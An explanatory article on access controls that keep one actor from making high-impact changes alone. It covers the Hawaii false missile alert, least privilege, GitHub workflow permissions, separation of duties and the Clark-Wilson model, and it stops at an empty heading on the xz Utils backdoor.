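# Access controls that stop one actor from making a high-impact change alone

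## What one actor can do to a system, and which changes are high-impact

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to a system. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to things such as networks, data and applications. Most of these decisions are routine, and a wrong one does little harm. But someone with the right login can also delete a company's live servers, empty a treasury, copy an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or rewrite the instructions that a chatbot follows. These are high-impact changes, meaning that their worst plausible outcome is severe, widespread or hard to reverse. Organisations have a handful of controls to stop one person, stolen account or program from making such a change alone. An emergency agency in Hawaii lacked one of these controls in January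 2018, and official investigators documented the result almost minute by minute.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On Saturday 13 January 2018, one officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, which issues the state's public warnings, sent a false warning of an inbound ballistic missile to a state of more than 1.4 million people. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) set out the sequence for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The agency was running an unannounced missile drill at its morning shift change. At 8:05 the outgoing supervisor phoned the watch centre, posing as US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included a line from the script for a real attack: "this is not a drill". Three warning officers heard it on speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal picked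 a live template from a drop-down menu that mixed live and test templates. A prompt asked whether the officer was sure, in the same words that appeared for a test, and the officer clicked yes. The warning went out on phones, televisions and radios at 8:07.

Accounts differ on why the officer sent the alert. Oliveira (2018), in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, the state's own inquiry, recorded that the officer activated the real alert "erroneously" during a drill that everyone else present had recognised. The officer claimed in a written statement to have sincerely believed the attack was real. Wiley's team could not interview the officer and declined to judge, but the FCC accepted the claim in its final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The reason affects which safeguard would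 work. A better-worded prompt may catch a mistaken click, but it won't stop someone who thinks a missile is on its way, because that person means to send the alert and will confirm it.

A second person could have caught either error. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the Senate on behalf of the FCC that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only one employee was mistaken. That seems right for this case, provided the other officers heard the recording correctly.

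Wiley found no requirement for an officer to check with a colleague or supervisor before sending an alert. However, a separate state review, Hara's *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (2018), found that some but not all shifts required two people for a missile alert, and that the software had no feature to enforce this. Nobody could have stopped the message after it was sent, either. McGinnis testified that the wireless carriers relayed it within seconds and that the alert systems give them no discretion to question what they receive. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the gateway through which 1,030 authorities send their alerts. Its staff cannot tell a mistaken alert from a genuine one, according to DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the Homeland Security department's inspector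 general.

The correction took 38 minutes. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmission but did not recall the messages already on people's screens or tell anyone that the danger was false. It posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but did not send a correction over the channels that had carried the alert until 8:45. It had no procedure for a false alarm, and staff called FEMA for advice before sending the correction. Oliveira concluded that they mistakenly thought they had to call, but they later told DHS OIG that they knew they needed no permission and thought it prudent to ask.

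That same day the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced a two-person rule for tests and real missile notifications. According to Wiley, two credentialed warning officers must sign in and validate the transmission of every alert and test. Oliveira also wanted the software to require a supervisor's password, which would have prevented people from skipping the procedure if they forgot it.

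### Who is asking, and whether the system should permit it

An actor is anyone or anything that can ask a system to do something, such as a person, an account, a program, or an AI agent (a model with tools and credentials that chooses its own actions to reach a goal). A privilege, or permission, lets an actor perform a given operation on a given resource. According to NIST's glossary, an authority defines privileges and writes them into policy or rules, so somebody decided that a warning officer could alert the whole state. Organisations usually grant privileges in bundles that match a job, called roles. In Hawaii, the warning officer's role covered both test and live alerts, through one interface and one login.

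A system handles a request with two separate checks, authentication and authorisation. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user or process, and authorisation as evaluating whether to permit a request from that party. (The chapter uses "role" for the identity that authentication establishes, which is a different sense from the one above.) An authorisation check can consider the specific action, the details of the request, where it came from and the rate of similar requests, as well as the requester's identity.

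The Hawaiian software authenticated and authorised the officer as its owners had configured it to. The officer had a valid login with the necessary privilege, and the authorisation step did not require a second person.

Authentication is also limited because someone other than the account holder may use a session that is already logged in. In Oliveira's log, a colleague told the officer at the terminal to send the cancellation. The officer did not respond, so another employee took over the mouse and sent it. The log records no change of login, so the software presumably attributed the cancellation to the first officer.

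An administrative interface is the set of commands that staff use to install, reconfigure, repair or shut down a system. Barrett and colleagues regard it as arguably more important for security than the functions customers use, because a typing error there can cause a catastrophic outage or expose huge amounts of data, and attackers seek it out for the same reason. An audit log is a record of who did what, when and ideally why. An entry is useful evidence if it identifies the exact configuration file an engineer installed, but much less useful if it shows only that the engineer opened a general command session on a server, because nearly everything done in that session remains unknown.

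### Mistakes, insiders and stolen accounts

Barrett and colleagues suggest that engineers consider what damage they could deliberately do to their organisation, and then what their worst honest mistake could be. The answers tend to be similar because the same privileges limit the damage in both cases.

The alert terminal shows this well. The actual sender made an honest mistake. A malicious insider in the same chair, say an officer with a grudge, would have needed the same clicks and met the same prompt. An outsider with a stolen account might not have needed the chair at all. Oliveira's log records that the employee who wrote the correction logged in remotely over an encrypted connection, so at least one account could reach the public from outside the building. (The agency said that no hacking had taken place.)

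The same three risks apply to programs. Barrett and colleagues describe an automated tool that logs in to a company's web servers to install a configuration file, with all the permissions of an ordinary login. A bug in the tool can take down every server at once. Anyone who steals its credentials, or any insider who can alter its code, controls all the servers.

Mistakes, malicious insiders and stolen accounts call for partly different remedies. Someone making a mistake would welcome being stopped and doesn't try to hide. A malicious insider knows the procedures, can choose a quiet moment and can make a bad request look ordinary. Someone using a stolen account usually knows less about the organisation but has no job to lose. A confirmation prompt therefore helps only with mistakes, and stronger passwords do little against people who are authorised to have one. Limiting what a single account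 can do works in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the user's intentions.

How common each route is depends heavily on what one counts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of breaches to miscellaneous errors and 3% to privilege misuse, its nearest category to the malicious insider. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026), an account of the same report, puts stolen credentials at 13% and software vulnerabilities, now the most common point of entry, at 31%. The first pair of figures classifies breaches by type of incident and the second by point of entry, so the two pairs can't be ranked against each other. Both also leave out incidents in which no data leaks, such as an engineer accidentally wiping a live database or the one involving the officer in Hawaii. The figures therefore probably understate how much of the damage from high-impact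 changes begins with an honest mistake.

### Stopping a change and finding out about it

Preventive controls act before a change takes effect, while detective controls, such as audit logs and alarms, reveal it afterwards. For many changes, though not all, fast detection is nearly as good as prevention. If someone spoils a page on an internal website, for example, a colleague notices and restores the old version.

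In Hawaii, detection was about as fast as possible. The sender's own phone sounded the alert at 8:08, one minute after transmission. The public still waited another 37 minutes for a correction over the same channels, and even an instant correction would have reached people who had already read the warning. Copying secret data is harder to undo, because the thief still has the copy even if the log records the theft perfectly.

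Logs do deter some harmful actions, since an employee who expects colleagues to review an action may decide against it. Deterrence doesn't prevent mistakes, though, and it is weaker against someone using a stolen account, because the log shows the victim's name. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a skilled insider can trivially bypass many tools that record command sessions.

A second sign-off delays true warnings along with false ones, and a real missile might have left only minutes to take shelter. The checklist for a missile alert, as Oliveira reproduced it, came with a note about the urgency of getting the message out. With two officers in the same room, the delay is probably seconds, which seems worthwhile. The choice would be much harder for a station with one officer on nights. Requiring a second person for everything would be worse still, so an organisation has to choose which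 actions need one. Barrett and colleagues also advise against protecting all access to the same degree.

### Deciding which changes deserve extra control

Four properties of a change do most of the work here.

**Severity** is how bad the worst plausible outcome would be, which the usual outcome doesn't reliably predict. Hawaii's warning staff had completed the missile checklist 26 times, by Oliveira's count, before it led to a false alarm. Severity also includes harm that outlasts the event. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the false alarm had damaged the credibility of alerts, which is dangerous in a real emergency.

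**Reach** is how many people or systems a change affects. DHS OIG describes an error in Monterey Park, California, that was similar to Hawaii's but made by a city instead of a state. The city meant to send a test but sent a live message, and it had no function for cancelling it. McGinnis used reach as the threshold when she announced that the FCC planned to advise having more than one credentialed person validate alerts that affect a significant percentage of the population.

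**Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo the change, and how difficult that would be. Deleting a file is a nuisance if it has a tested backup, but the loss may be permanent if the actor deletes the backup too.

**Speed** is how quickly the damage is complete compared with how quickly someone could step in. Carriers took seconds to relay the Hawaiian alert, and the agency took five minutes to cancel it. Designers have some control over this speed. Barrett and colleagues recommend sending a new configuration file to a small group of servers and checking their health before sending it to the rest, so that a bad file does limited harm before somebody notices.

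Whether detection is enough depends largely on how fast a change spreads and whether it can be reversed. A severe change that spreads slowly and can be reliably undone may need only good monitoring. If the damage is fast and permanent, the control has to act before the change is made.

Barrett and colleagues offer a simpler example grid for a company with thousands of operations to sort. It rates each combination of resource sensitivity and access type by the damage that access could allow if the wrong actor had it.

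| Resource | Who normally has access | Read | Write | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone in the company | Low | Low | High |
| Sensitive | Groups with a business purpose | Medium/high | Medium | High |
| Highly sensitive | Nobody permanently | High | High | High |

Infrastructure access means the administrative ability to bypass normal access controls, for example by reducing logging, changing encryption requirements or logging in to a machine directly. It is rated high in every row, even for public material. Someone with this access can disable the logging that would reveal its misuse, so an organisation cannot rely on detection to control it.

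Four invented operations show how the grid works.

| Operation | Place in the grid | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| An employee edits the canteen menu on the staff website | Public, write | Low |
| A support worker opens a customer's payment record | Sensitive, read | Medium/high |
| A researcher copies an AI model's weights | Highly sensitive, read | High |
| An engineer turns off logging on the server that holds the canteen menu | Public, infrastructure | High |

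Read access can do harm, as in the third line, because it is enough to make a copy that the owner cannot take back.

The Hawaiian alert shows a weakness in the grid. Its rows are labelled by who may see a resource, and the text of a missile warning was not secret. Someone who classified by secrecy alone would file the alert under "public, write" and rate it low. Barrett and colleagues allow services and interfaces to be classified as well as data, and on that basis the power to send a live alert belongs in the bottom row, where no one has permanent access. But the person filling in the grid has to recognize this, which they can do by asking about severity, reach, reversibility and speed.

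Once an organisation knows which changes are high-impact, it can limit them in several ways. Least privilege limits what one actor may do by granting only the privileges its current task needs. Separation of duties and multi-party authorisation require more than one person to take part in a change or agree to it. Time-limited elevation limits how long an actor keeps a strong privilege.

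## Least privilege: only the authority the task needs

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that if fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses it.

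"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" uses an airline to show how authority can differ between jobs. A reservation agent makes and cancels bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent also needs to print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

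Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the military rule of need-to-know as an example of least privilege. Need-to-know covers only who may learn a piece of information, while least privilege also covers who may change, delete or run something. A payroll auditor, for example, may need to read every salary in a company but have no reason to edit any of them.

Separation of privilege, another principle on their list, holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can keep the keys and one careless or dishonest keyholder can't open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. Least privilege limits how many things one person can do, while separation of privilege requires a second person for a particular action. An organisation can apply either without the other. Hawaii's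 false missile alert would still have gone out if the warning officer's account had been able to send missile alerts and do nothing else.

The list had eight principles in all. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), it grew out of a list of five that Saltzer had published a year earlier, based on his experience with Multics, an early shared computer system. The other six are:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the protective machinery small and simple enough for people to inspect it thoroughly.
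- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule permits it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on secret keys and passwords, and never on keeping the design itself secret.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

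Least privilege depends heavily on defaults. If a system refuses everything that no rule permits, a mistake in the rules usually locks someone out, and that person complains. A mistake in a system that permits everything no rule forbids lets someone in, and may well go unnoticed. Similarly, people report a privilege missing from their account the same day, while an excess one can remain for years.

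### Authority that comes with every command

Ambient authority is power that applies to every command an actor runs, whether or not the command needs it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of logging in as root, the account on a Unix computer that can do anything. Suppose an engineer logged in as root wants to empty a temporary folder and mistypes its name. The computer checks that the command came from root and deletes whatever the mistyped name refers to, which might be the company's data. From an ordinary account, the same typo would probably produce an error message.

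This is one reason many administrators work from an ordinary account and use a command called sudo, which runs a single instruction with root's powers. They then have to choose to use that dangerous authority each time.

Programs usually inherit the authority of whoever starts them. If root opens a text editor, the editor can overwrite any file on the machine, and so can any malicious code in its add-ons. The remedy is to attach authority to a particular operation, so a program that needs to replace one file can replace that file and do nothing else. How fully a designer can achieve this depends on the kind of access the system offers.

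### Four ways to push a configuration file

A configuration file holds a web server's settings, such as a list of internet addresses to block. Barrett and colleagues recommend that engineers keep the file in a system that records every change, have a colleague review each change, and use an automated tool to deliver the updated file to the servers. The tool needs access to each server, and they compare several ways to provide it.

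The simplest way to give the tool access is a full remote shell, an ordinary login over an encrypted connection. Most companies already have this kind of access, so it takes little extra code. But the login lets the tool do everything the web server's own account can do, when it only needs to write the file and restart the web server.

Companies can also send the configuration file as a package through the channel they use to install software updates. In a simple version, each server checks a central store on a schedule and installs whatever is new. Any safeguards on the channel, such as signatures or health checks, then protect both programs and settings. But a list of addresses to block, for example, may need to reach every server as fast as is safe, and rebuilding a server's whole software package that often may take too many resources or be too disruptive.

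A forced command keeps the encrypted login but limits the tool's key so that it can run only one short script. The script accepts a configuration file, checks that it makes sense and restarts the web server. Logging the file, or its hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), records essentially the whole session. This works well for one task but gets hard to manage for many, because each needs its own key and script.

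A dedicated receiver is a small program that runs beside or inside the web server and accepts configuration files. Google's own configuration management is much like the version that runs inside the server. The receiver is flexible, but a company that uses one has to write and maintain more code.

| Way in | What a bug in the tool could do | What a thief with the tool's credentials could do | Audit log | Fit with least privilege |
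|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote shell | Run a wrong command on every server and take them all down | Read the web server's data, replace its program or stop it permanently | Poor | Poor |
| Software-update channel | Send a faulty package to every server | Install a malicious package, if the channel accepts one | Good | Varies |
| Forced command | Send a bad file that the script's check misses, or restart every server at once | Send a harmful configuration file | Good | Good |
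| Dedicated receiver | Much the same as for the forced command | Send a harmful configuration file | Good | Good |

The ratings in the last two columns come from Barrett and colleagues, who also describe the dangers of the shell. The other dangers follow mostly from what each channel accepts. The software-update channel is the hardest to judge because, if it also installs the web server program, a thief who can publish packages may gain nearly as much as a thief with a shell.

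The two narrow options still leave a real risk. A configuration file controls much of what a web server does, so a thief who can send any file may be able to take over the server that way. Barrett and colleagues suggest having a separate system sign each file, so that the servers reject anything the delivery tool sends without a valid signature. Stealing the tool's credentials is then not enough to send a malicious file. (The thief could presumably still resend an old signed file, unless the servers check for that.)

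They also suggest a rate limiter, a separate program that must issue a token for each server before that server accepts an update. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and the limiter issues ten tokens a minute. If a bug tried to send a broken file to every server at once, the file would reach ten servers in the first minute and take 100 minutes to reach them all. This works only if different code controls the limiter and the delivery tool, since otherwise one bug could affect both.

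### How much privilege goes unused

Most organisations are far from least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both figures come from real data, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

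The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which compared the permissions that identities held with the ones they used, across more than 500 risk assessments of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. An identity is an account belonging to a person or a piece of software, and the software accounts outnumbered the human ones ten to one. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. More than half were what Microsoft calls super admins, with access to every permission and every resource.

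Microsoft had a commercial interest in a low number because the report promotes Entra Permissions Management, its product for finding and removing unused permissions. Simons (2023), a Microsoft vice president, offered readers a free risk assessment through the same product when announcing the report. If the 500 assessments came from similar offers, the organisations in the sample chose to take part and may differ from other organisations.

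The size of the catalogue also lowers the percentage. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms. An administrator who held all 40,000 and used 400 of them would score only 1%, even though a job with 400 different kinds of operation is quite varied. There are also good reasons to keep some unused permissions. If Microsoft counted use over 90 days, it would have counted the right to restore a backup as unused in any quarter without a disaster. The surplus is still a risk, since Microsoft classed more than half of all the permissions as high-risk.

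Other measurements also show that cloud identities use few of their permissions. In Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2% for 2023, based on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. Permiso, another cloud security company, found 5.3% across users and roles in 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. These companies all sell security products, and they used different methods. It seems safe to conclude that cloud accounts typically hold far more permissions than they use, but the change from 1% to 2% probably means very little.

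The GitHub figure has a different problem. GitHub is a site where developers store code in project folders called repositories. A workflow is an automated routine, such as one that tests every proposed change, and each run receives a temporary token with permission to act on the repository. For *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. The research team came mostly from universities and had no evident commercial stake, although they presented their own checking tool.

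The researchers searched workflow files for a line that sets the token's permissions and found it in about 900 files, or 0.2%. The other 99.8% left the setting out, and the default was permission to read and write. The researchers didn't measure what each workflow needed, so the figure mainly shows how many developers had changed a default. GitHub (2021) had only introduced the setting in April 2021, and the researchers' data ended that July. GitHub also let administrators choose a read-only default for a whole repository, which a search of workflow files would miss.

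The researchers also found their repositories by looking for actions carried out by GitHub's automation account. This favours workflows that act on the repository, some of which need write access. Their argument that such systems should almost never be able to change code is reasonable, but it's a judgement about what workflows ought to do.

GitHub (2023) later called the old default too permissive and made read-only the default for new organisations and repositories, but existing ones kept their settings.

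*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) gives a more recent estimate that is lower but still high. It examined 12,915 jobs (a job is one part of a workflow) from the most popular repositories that use GitHub's automation and found that 46.3% were over-privileged. The drop from 99.8% doesn't show a trend, because the samples, units and tests all differ.

Their worked example shows how a careful developer can still hand out too much. One job checks the formatting of documents in three steps:

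| Step | Permission it needs |
|---|---|
| Fetch the code | Read the repository's contents |
| List the files that a proposed change affects | Read proposed changes |
| Check those files and post comments | Write to proposed changes |

GitHub lets the developer set permissions for the job but not for each step, so the developer grants the job everything in the right-hand column, and all three steps share it. The step that lists files can then write to proposed changes, which includes approving them. Anyone who takes over that step could use the unneeded permission to fake the approval a colleague was supposed to give.

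Outside developers often write the code for such steps. In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, the component that lists files in this example, and altered it to print passwords and keys from the job's memory into its logs. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 affected repositories. A narrower GitHub token would have limited what the attacker could do with that token but wouldn't have protected the other keys in the same memory.

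### Objections, and what automation can trim

Keeping privileges small is a lot of work. Microsoft counted 51,000 cloud permissions in 2023. In practice people assign ready-made roles, which is partly why accounts end up with so many permissions. Barrett and colleagues accept that fine-grained rules are complex and can become overwhelming without good tools. They recommend that every service share the same authorisation code, so that engineers can add a check across the company with one change.

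Strict rules also stop legitimate work. GitHub warned that switching a workflow to read-only could break it, and that it is easy to miss a permission in a complex workflow. This encourages people to ask for too much, and Dark Reading explained that services tend to request every permission they might ever use so that they don't have to ask again. Strict rules can also limit who reads the code. Engineers who can read most of a company's source code learn from it, fix bugs outside their own area, and may notice a colleague's bad code. Barrett and colleagues therefore favour looser rules for less sensitive material, since locking everything down could make the company less secure in that respect.

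A refused user needs to know what to do next, but a detailed explanation can help an attacker work out the rules. Barrett and colleagues propose giving more help to more trusted users. A user with almost no privileges gets only a refusal, one with a few gets a reference code to pass to the support team, and a more privileged user might be told which group to join. Temporary privileges can cover some of the remaining cases.

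The objection that nobody understands the resulting rules is harder to answer. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way that a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current access isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on up the chain. Barrett and colleagues think that an organisation should always be able to tell who has access to a given piece of data. They also warn that if the language for writing rules is too simple, engineers end up scattering decisions through their programs, and if it is too general, people struggle to work out what a rule does. Small, clearly named operations make rules easier to understand. For example, "may install a configuration file" is much easier to check than a list of the commands someone may type.

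Trimming permissions automatically partly answers all three objections. GitHub released two tools for this. One records the requests a workflow makes to GitHub and lists the minimum permissions they needed, and the other combines the results of several runs. The developer applies the recommendation and can then remove the tools.

Past use is an imperfect guide to need. A workflow may need an extra permission only when something fails, and if nothing fails during the recorded runs, the tool will leave that permission out. The tool can also recommend too much, because a permission that someone has been misusing looks like one they need. Past use is an even poorer guide for AI agents, whose needs change from task to task. A developer should therefore check the recommendations, which brings back some of the work.

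Moazen and colleagues built Granite, a system that limits permissions more finely, for each step of a workflow. A separate program keeps the real token, and each step gets only an identifier. When a step sends a request to GitHub, that program supplies the real token if the rules for that step allow the request. The rules can depend on what started the workflow. For example, the component that lists files needs permission to read proposed changes when a proposed change triggered the job, and needs no permission otherwise.

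In tests on 46 repositories, every job that worked normally also worked under Granite, except one that it blocks by design. Steps took 7.9% longer on average. Across 42 over-privileged jobs, Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and stopped the attacks that the researchers reproduced. These results are good, but they come from the system's own designers. Granite runs only on machines that developers manage themselves, and someone has to review the rules before enforcing them.

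The evidence is thinner for cloud accounts. Microsoft reported that the share of inactive software accounts fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and credited its own product. It gave no comparison with organisations that didn't use the product, so it's hard to know how much of the fall the product caused.

### When the task itself needs a dangerous privilege

About one in six of the steps with write access kept it under Granite because they used it. Moazen and colleagues say their system doesn't prevent a step from misusing a permission it rightly holds. In the formatting job, the step that posts comments needs permission to write to proposed changes, and on GitHub that permission also lets it approve them. GitHub could fix this by making approval a separate permission.

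Finer permissions don't help when the task and the damage use the same operation. A program that publishes new versions of the code needs write access to the repository, so whoever controls the program can add a backdoor. Hawaii's warning officer needed to be able to send a live missile alert to do the job. An administrator who must be able to delete a customer's data on request can also delete it without a request. Least privilege can reduce the number of people and programs with such a power and limit the power to one repository or one customer, but the holder can still do the damage alone within those limits.

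An actor can also cause harm through another actor's privileges. Moazen and colleagues describe a job in which a malicious step has no permission to write to the repository. The step alters a file in the job's shared workspace, and a later step that does have permission saves the altered file to the repository as part of its normal work. The attacker's code ends up in the product even though every step stayed within its own permissions.

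The power to edit permissions is the hardest to narrow. Somebody has to add new employees, remove those who leave, and correct mistakes in the rules. Unless the system prevents it, that person can grant themselves any other privilege, use it, and then revoke it.

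## Separation of duties: dividing one change among several roles

Least privilege doesn't help when one job includes every step of a dangerous change, since whoever does the job needs all the privileges involved. Separation of duties divides those steps among different people so that none of them can complete the change alone. For example, if one employee orders goods and another authorises the payment, an employee who wants to pay a fake supplier has to fool or recruit a colleague.

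Separation of duties gives the second person a different job and often different evidence, whereas joint approval has two people approve the same act. Two directors who both sign a cheque usually see the same paperwork, so one forged invoice can fool them both. A warehouse worker who confirms deliveries will notice that the goods never came. Hawaii's rule that two warning officers validate each alert is joint approval. Under separation of duties, one officer might have confirmed the threat with the military, and another could have sent the alert only after that confirmation.

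### Maker and checker

Banks use a simple form of separation called the maker-checker rule. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and a different employee, the checker, confirms it before any money moves.

In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland described the RGL250, a sealed, hand-held device that financial institutions were using in 1990 to divide the authorization of a payment among several people. Several thousand were in use. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, then checked the details on a small screen and approved them in either order. The device computed an eight-digit code from the instruction only after both officers had approved it. The sender attached the code to the telex or fax, and the receiving branch recomputed it to check that nobody had forged or altered the message.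 Each morning managers activated one or two officers from each team, to make collusion harder.

The clerk did not log in, so the device could not check whether the maker and the checkers were different people. A Green officer could have typed in a payment and approved it, but would still have needed approval from someone on the Yellow team. The device enforced joint approval but left the separation of entry from approval to office practice. Nash and Poland explained that this matched how the institutions assigned blame, because they held officers responsible for the accuracy of the clerks' work.

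### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that military computer security is mainly about keeping secrets, while commercial security is mainly about keeping records correct. They proposed a model with two main defences against fraud and error.

One defence is the well-formed transaction, in which users can change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. A payment program, for example, takes money from one account and adds the same amount to another. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and blocks everything else.

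Consistent records can still be false. A program can check that an invoice matches an order, but not that the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson's other defence, separation of duty, addresses this by having different people perform the parts of an operation, so that a false record requires more than one of them to be wrong or dishonest.

A purchase can have four steps: order the goods, record the invoice and compare it with the order, confirm that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and authorise payment. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, pointed out that requiring a different person for every step may be too strict, since it may be fine for the person who placed the order to record the invoice too. A company could instead require at least three people across the four steps and bar whoever orders the goods from authorising the payment.

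### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation prevents anyone from ever holding two conflicting roles, while dynamic separation allows a person to hold both but never to use both on the same item.

Nash and Poland illustrated the difference with an office that processes invoices. Under static separation, only clerks enter invoices, only purchasing officers verify them and only supervisors authorise payment. They said that offices do not usually work this way. A purchasing officer with spare time will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But officers never verify invoices they entered themselves.

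To enforce this, they proposed that each invoice carry a label with a space for every step. When someone completes a step, the system writes that person's user ID in its space. Before the next step, the system checks that the user may perform that type of step and that their ID is not already recorded for another step on the invoice. If somebody alters the invoice in a way that invalidates earlier steps, the system clears those entries and people have to repeat those steps.

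Dynamic separation can still halt work. At lunchtime, the only person present who can verify an invoice may be the one who entered it. Nash and Poland warned that if the rules leave staff no way to proceed, they will break them, for example by borrowing passwords. They suggested letting another authorised colleague redo the entry step and take responsibility for it, so the first person can verify the invoice. This keeps two people involved, although a hurried colleague may well sign for the entry without reading it.

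Static separation needs no history of who did what, but it can fail when people change jobs. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order. His employer then replaces his permission to order goods with permission to authorise payments, and he authorises payment for his own order. Static separation doesn't prevent this because Bob never held both permissions at once. The company could prevent it by closing any open orders before changing Bob's role, or by keeping a history of who acted on them.

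The US standard for role-based access control uses the term "dynamic separation of duty" for a weaker rule, which stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues showed that this doesn't separate duties, because a user can do the first step in one role, log out, then log in with the other role and finish the task. The rule belongs with least privilege, since it limits what one mistake or one hijacked session can do.

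### The formal condition

Li and colleagues gave static separation an exact definition. Let P be the set of privileges that a task needs, and let k be the minimum number of people it should take to complete the task. (k is at least 2 and no larger than the number of privileges in P.) The condition is that no k − 1 users together hold all of P. In symbols, for every choice of users u₁, …, uₖ₋₁:

priv(u₁) ∪ … ∪ priv(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ P

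Here priv(u) is the set of privileges that user u holds, ∪ combines sets, and ⊉ means "does not contain all of".

Suppose a small software team has three privileges that matter, so P = {write, approve, release}.

| User | Write a change | Approve a change | Release a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |

For k = 2, the team checks each user separately. Ana can't release, Ben can't write or approve, and Cy can't write or release, so nobody has all of P and the condition holds. For k = 3, the team checks each pair, and the condition fails because Ana and Ben together have every privilege in P. If the team takes approval away from Ana, each person has exactly one privilege, so every pair lacks one and the condition holds for k = 3 as well.

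The team can pass the test for k = 2 without having an independent review. Ana can write and approve a change herself, and Ben may release it assuming that somebody has checked it. To prevent this, the team needs another condition, with P = {write, approve} and k = 2. The team fails this condition because Ana has both permissions.

Li and colleagues proved that checking the condition is coNP-complete in general. In practice, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large system, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A violation is easy to prove by adding up the privileges of the offending group of users, but confirming that the condition holds may require a program to rule out an enormous number of groups. The proof works by showing that a well-known hard problem, choosing a few sets that together cover every item on a list, can be restated as a check of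 this condition.

The difficulty of the check depends mostly on k, the minimum number of people a change must involve. In a company with 1,000 users, a simple program checks 1,000 individuals for k = 2 and 499,500 pairs for k = 3, which is still easy. For k = 6, there are about 8 trillion groups of five to check. Few organisations want six people involved in one change, so the theoretical result probably matters little for this check.

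This difficulty matters more when organisations take the usual shortcut of declaring certain roles incompatible, so that, for example, nobody can be both an author and an approver. A program can quickly confirm that every user obeys these exclusions, but that may not be enough. If an administrator adds the approve privilege to the author role, every user still obeys the exclusions, but authors can now approve their own work. Li and colleagues proved that confirming that the exclusions guarantee the condition is also coNP-complete, even when k = 2 and each exclusion covers just two roles. However, a program can translate the question into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well.

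Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a related safety problem in a newer access-control model and found that, under mild assumptions, it is also coNP-complete. Their algorithm was much faster than trying every combination, but it ran close to its worst case on real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

A more common mistake is probably listing P incorrectly. If Ana can also log in to the live server and replace the program there, she can make the change without approval or release. The team has to run the check on every set of privileges sufficient to make the change, including those people hold for repairs.

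### Author, reviewer and release builder

Before software reaches its users, an author writes a change, a reviewer examines it, and a builder turns the source code into the package that people install. Each role should belong to a different person, although the builder can instead be an automated system that neither the author nor the reviewer can alter.

Having someone other than the author review a change addresses bad changes to the source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software from tampering, gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency platform. A contractor with access to the platform's code changed it to redirect cryptocurrency to themselves. According to SLSA, a second reviewer could have caught this, which is plausible because the change was visible in the source code.

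Source code review doesn't protect customers if the package they receive differs from the reviewed source. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, according to SLSA, the attacker took over the system that built the product and inserted malicious code during each build. Customers would have received the malicious version even if reviewers had correctly approved every line of the source.

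### The xz Utils backdoor

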